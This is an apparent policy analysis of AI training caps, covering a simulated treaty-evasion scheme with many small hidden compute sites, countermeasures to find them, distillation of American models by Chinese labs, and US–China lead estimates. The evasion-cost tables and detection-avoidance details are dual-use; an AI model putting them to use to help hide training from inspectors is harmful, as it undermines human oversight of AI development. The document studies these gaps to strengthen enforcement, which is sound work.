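Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested how well his institute's draft treaty would hold up against a developer determined to evade it. He imagines a rich developer that trains one model across many sites, each within the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents, while authorities search for the sites using satellites, power records and inspections. Each site has a 100-megabit connection, and the developer can train for about two years.

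The time limit comes from a simple argument. If chips, methods and budgets keep improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early, so there is a maximum useful length for a run:

***T* = 1 ÷ (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)**

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty slows growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which extends *T* to 740 days. As a side effect, a treaty that restricts research gives cheats more time before their methods become outdated. Under a cap that did not restrict research, a developer who wanted to finish in four and a half months would need more than five times as many chips as one who took 740 days.

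His simulator then finds the cheapest network for several targets:

| Compute after losses from scattering | Hidden sites | Ordinary run that would give equal quality | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

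Quality lags behind compute in the larger networks because a small site can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. Spending $3.8 billion would break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, as Rahman concludes, but the resulting model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run with a fifth of that compute. He thinks his measure penalizes models trained somewhat longer than is efficient too heavily, since developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run. That reason hardly applies to the largest network, which would use about 50 times the efficient amount of text.

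The bigger problem for MIRI's ban is the low cost of reaching 10^24 FLOP, which has little to do with distributed training. A single site with 16 H100s could nearly reach that total in two years. If someone evading the ban had only six months, two sites would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, whereas the 34-site network would still exceed it.

All these figures are extrapolations. The experiments behind them used models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies, while the networks in the table use models about six to sixteen times as large and sometimes thousands of sites. Under more cautious assumptions about one technique, the quality of a model trained across 2,000 sites falls by 49%. Rahman also assumes that the cheat has enough good text, which would be tens of trillions of tokens for the largest runs. But Covenant-72B performed better in several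 respects than he originally assumed, and methods are still improving.

### The memory limit

MIRI's original draft limited only the computing power of an unmonitored cluster. Nvidia's older A100 chip is about a third as fast as an H100 but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory. A site could therefore stay within the limit with 50 A100s, which would have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. More memory lets the site train a larger model, which reduces the main disadvantage of a small site.

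MIRI has since added the limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which would reduce the site to 16 A100s, or about five H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) said in April that the change nearly doubles a cheat's costs and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published in May, keeps the fivefold figure but says a 10^25 FLOP model would cost only about 50% more, which would raise the cost from $31 million to roughly $46 million. The largest model that fits on one site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.

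MIRI overstates the effect of the change when it says the change closes the loophole. The two sites that reach 10^24 FLOP in Rahman's table each have 16 H100s, so they already comply with the memory limit and would still cost $1.6 million. The 4,706 sites in the largest network have the same hardware. The limit mostly hinders networks between these two sizes.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if a memory limit proves insufficient, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, though this would require more intrusive tracking. This wouldn't help much in the cases at the bottom of the table. If the limit were halved to eight chips, a cheater would need four hidden sites instead of two, but still only 32 chips in total.

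### Finding the sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
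| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slower internet connections would make training far more expensive, but they would be hard to impose. At 10 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so the government would have to slow household internet drastically to reach that speed.

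*The Closing Window* proposes asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though it concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection. Rahman is more pessimistic because each site in his scenario could use less than 40 megabits per second, and providers can't read encrypted traffic.

People may be easier to find than data. Somebody has to buy the chips, install them and repair them at every site, and any of those people could report the operation. Suppose each site has its own technician and each technician has a 1% chance of talking. With *n* sites:

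**chance that at least one talks = 1 − 0.99^*n***

The chance is 29% for 34 sites and 82% for five times as many. The memory limit could therefore help more by forcing the cheat to involve more people than by raising the cost of hardware. But one trusted team could look after many sites, and MIRI's warning is about technicians visiting tens of thousands of nodes, far more than in the largest network in Rahman's table. Whistleblowers would also be less likely to come forward in a country whose government ran the network.

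Inspectors who found one site might discover evidence that led to the rest. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year under their nuclear arms treaty, which Rahman cites as a precedent. He advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because training that uses newer methods can continue after some sites are lost. Investigators could also trace spending. A private company would struggle to hide purchases of $441 million, but $1.6 million is an ordinary sum for a business to spend on computers.

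A chip registry has the same weakness. The network of 34 sites needs only 544 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to fail to trace roughly a million chips. The largest network needs about 75,000, which would be much harder to gather unnoticed. Rahman adds that someone evading the registry could mix older, unregistered chips with newer ones.

Milton Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. His argument is persuasive against a cap that 32 chips can exceed, but much less so for larger runs, which still need many specialised chips from a few factories. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and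 computers in the world. Plan A would consider limiting or redesigning consumer chips if production headed towards twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Better training methods could make this a problem sooner.

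## A cap in one country and progress in others

Even a cap that no American company could evade would leave foreign developers free to carry on. Opponents of an American cap argue that it would slow American developers while Chinese developers continued at their present speed and overtook them, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the cap was meant to avoid. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". The Dossier predicts that even a treaty would slow "exactly one country: ours", because nobody could verify China's compliance.

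The first step holds for any cap that works. The second and third depend on how large the American lead is and how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies.

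Other estimates cover only models with downloadable weights, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November the gap looked likely to grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested it could reach nine months as American rules made chips harder to rent and American companies made their models harder to copy.

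None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes how long ago US models were at China's current level from how long China will take to reach the current US level. The second is a forecast that depends on China's chips, staff and methods. The relevant question for a cap is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*.

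The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP's August report, which made the case for preparing to pace AI research, had estimated the whole country's compute advantage at tenfold, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at ninefold.

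A simple calculation gives nearly the same lead. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, the two together are worth 13.5 times as much compute each year. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute then reaches any given capability later by:

**lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln 16 ÷ ln 13.5 = 1.07 years**

That is just under 13 months, and a ratio of nine or ten would give ten or eleven months. But Epoch AI observes a gap of only about half the 13 months, so Chinese laboratories are doing better than one would expect from their chips alone.

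### Distillation

IFP's explanation is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation saves the most when the original training was expensive. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Their models find good solutions through many failed attempts, and a developer copying them can collect those solutions without repeating the failures.

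Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation (Toner 2026, testimony to the US Senate). In September it linked more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. Other developers can benefit without using an American model themselves, because they can distil from a Chinese model that was distilled from one (CNAS 2026).

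IFP estimated the effect of distillation in months using experiments such as one in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP concluded that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which agrees with the formula, since ln 4 is half of ln 16.

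The experiment is good evidence that copying works, but it used a small model, and DeepSeek owned both the teacher and the student, so it is poor evidence of how much copying helps at the frontier. The close match between the estimate and Epoch AI's seven months is also weaker evidence than it seems, because better methods at Chinese laboratories would explain equally well why the gap is smaller than their chips imply.

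ChinaTalk thinks the dependence goes beyond distillation and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Companies that sell training tasks charge American laboratories a high price for the newest ones, then sell them more widely and cheaply months later. Techniques spread through publications, gossip and spying. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this.

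American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Someone who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and each action the model takes, and can check the code by running it. Chinese AI developers seem to have copied most in software, which matters because AI research is largely software work.

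### What slowing down would cost

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects Chinese progress to slow once American models and methods stop improving. It doesn't show how it arrived at a year. During a halt, American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models, and Chinese developers could copy those until they caught up. The lack of new American models and methods to learn from would therefore delay China more in overtaking the United States than in catching up.

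Most proposals would slow American companies rather than stop them. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting their compute, or their use of AI in research, would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. The formula gives a rough idea of why, and of what could go wrong. In the table, American and Chinese companies both start by devoting 66% of their compute to improving models. The American share then falls to 20%, as for Dean and Larsen's slower company, or to an effective 10% under the AI Futures Project's rule, while the Chinese share stays at 66%.

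| American share for improving models | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 4.8 | 7 months | 3.5 months | 1 month |
| 10% | 2.4 | 4 months | 2 months | None |

Both ways of counting the benefit of copying fit today's gap, but they give different results if the United States slows down. The first is probably closer to the truth when the gap is small, because a follower can't copy what the leader doesn't know. Hindustan Times reports a comparison of the follower to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. Even so, a two-month lead is small. The last row may also overstate the American lead, since the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research, which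 Chinese developers could read.

A fixed cap on the size of training runs would hold back American developers more than a limit on shares of compute, which lets American compute keep growing. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would keep American runs at or below that size, but Chinese companies already rent enough chips abroad to exceed it. If only one country adopts a cap, its law should probably let officials raise the cap as the training compute of foreign models approaches it.

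Amodei's waiting period looks more manageable by comparison, since Lifland expects it to delay fully automated AI research by about two months, less than a third of a seven-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If a company started selling a new model before its waiting period ended, a Chinese laboratory could use the model for research through a reseller while the company that built it could not. The AI Futures Project welcomes early public access under its nine-month rule, but that access would help competitors in the same way.

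Delaying the release of models has the opposite effect. If copying saves Chinese companies about six months and American companies delay each release by six months, the models available to copy will be about six months older. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. Release delays don't slow training, although a government could combine them with limits that do.

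### Whether China could overtake without American help

Some dispute that distillation explains so much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that outputs from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan told a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. About half of the researchers at the leading AI conference are of Chinese origin. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign processing of existing data, and calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic described "very mixed".

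Recent trends gave this view some support. In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking of coding models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also found that the length of task open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months even without an American cap. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the trend already looks doubtful. By late November the best American model on sale scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47.

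Chinese companies have their own reasons to stop copying other companies' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports his view that copying Claude could help ByteDance keep catching up but would hardly let it overtake Claude. An American slowdown, or better defences against distillation, would push other Chinese companies to stop distilling too. They would fall behind at first, but 2026 estimates of China's dependence might not hold after several years of an American cap.

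Chip supply is a firmer obstacle. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. Even Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Kimi K3 also relied on American chips, if the White House is right that Moonshot AI trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. But Chinese chip production is growing, and a long cap would give it more time to grow. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from 16 to four, the American lead from compute alone would drop to about six months, not counting any copying.

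The Chinese government could also gather the country's chips into one project while the United States left its own divided among competitors. *Why America Wins*, an earlier post by the AI Futures Project, describes this as a way for China to catch up. The threat would be serious with a five-to-one American lead, the ratio used in that post, but less so if each American technology giant has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, as Hindustan Times reports.

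Theft could erase the lead whatever the ratio. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If China stole the weights of a model that can do AI research, it would need chips only to run the model, not to train it. The AI Futures Project uses the risk of theft to argue for slowing down. It says a company that races ahead with poor security may have its strongest model stolen soon after finishing it, so a country that improved its security first might end up with a larger lead. Slowing down would have this effect only if companies used the time to improve their security, which Anthropic says it is doing during its present delay.

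### Speeding up again

If China gets too close, the AI Futures Project's fallback is for the United States to speed up again. Companies would still have the chips and could move them from serving customers back to training. But the largest runs have mostly taken two to four months, so with a seven-month lead the government would have as little as three months to notice the danger, agree on it and let companies prepare. With the two-month lead in the last row of the table, it would already be too late for a new large run.

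The hardest part could be noticing that another country is overtaking. Public releases show where Chinese laboratories were some time ago, and a government that hoped to overtake would have good reason to keep its best model secret. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign AI development, and any fallback of this kind would need them to do so.

How quickly a country could relax a limit also depends on the limit's legal form. A regulator could quickly relax a limit it had set, but under the Sanders–Casar bill the pause would last until a new department had staff and safety rules. Lawmakers could write in an exception to the pause beforehand, for example by letting companies resume once a Chinese model came within a stated distance on an agreed index. Companies that wanted to resume would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so someone else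 should measure it.

Parrack still thinks the United States can risk slowing down, because its advantage in compute will matter more as AI improves. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If he is right, the United States could catch up faster in a few years than it could today. But there would also be less warning of a secret Chinese project, which could improve quickly too once its models did their own research.

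### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The last step of the objection depends on values as much as evidence. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei takes a similar view. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

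In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a slower pace that still keeps the United States ahead cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If a Chinese lead were half as bad as a takeover, the slowdown would have to raise the chance of one by 70 percentage points to cancel this benefit. Someone who thought the slowdown cut takeover risk only from 2% to 1% would reject it if it raised that chance by more than two points. People who disagree about an American cap may therefore agree on how far behind China is and differ mainly on how dangerous AI is.

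The calculation leaves out the risk from Chinese AI. If China overtook the United States and then lost control of its own models, the American cap would only have postponed the disaster.

### What a joint limit would add

The AI Futures Project thinks an American limit on its own can gain at most a year or so of extra time, while an international one could gain years and potentially decades. An international limit would give governments time to test complicated rules and correct them, and would let them aim for a lower level of risk because no competitor would be catching up.

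A joint limit is also slower to arrange and harder to check. The two governments would have to agree on auditors and rely on inspections that could withstand deception by a state. If they started without preparation, the group expects that each might need to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Under a cap in the United States alone, an American company could keep using its chips to serve customers.

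An American limit could be a step towards a joint one. China might follow because it also wants safe AI, and the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States tighten its limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China accelerates. Chinese restraint has some precedent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Those rules mostly concerned political content and delayed releases rather than training, but they show that Beijing will slow its own companies when it sees a threat.

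### Washington and Beijing

Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted the idea of slowing down. Both rejected it when Amodei called for it in September, and the state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments planned to begin an AI safety dialogue in November. Common Dreams' opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* complained that the leaders had talked mostly about trade and resources.

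IFP had suggested in August that the United States use its talks with China to develop guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking them. Such guidelines would fall far short of a limit on training, and even the outline of a limit still looked distant at the end of the year. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were planning for the possibility that no deal could be reached, and ChinaTalk published an analysis that month of what the United States could do without a deal. The United States had meanwhile moved towards holding China back, with the November rule on rented chips.

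Beijing objects to that policy as well as to Amodei's proposal, and now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice and an attempt at technological hegemony. A Fudan University commentary, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Xi committed China to open-source AI in a July speech in Shanghai. Requiring developers to keep strong models' weights secret would conflict with that commitment, but a cap on training compute would not necessarily do so.

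Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Washington might therefore do better to propose equal limits than limits that preserve its lead, although American supporters of a cap often defend it by arguing that the US would stay ahead. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing models openly. But based on China's handling of Covid, she expects that it would close itself off and not share what had happened.
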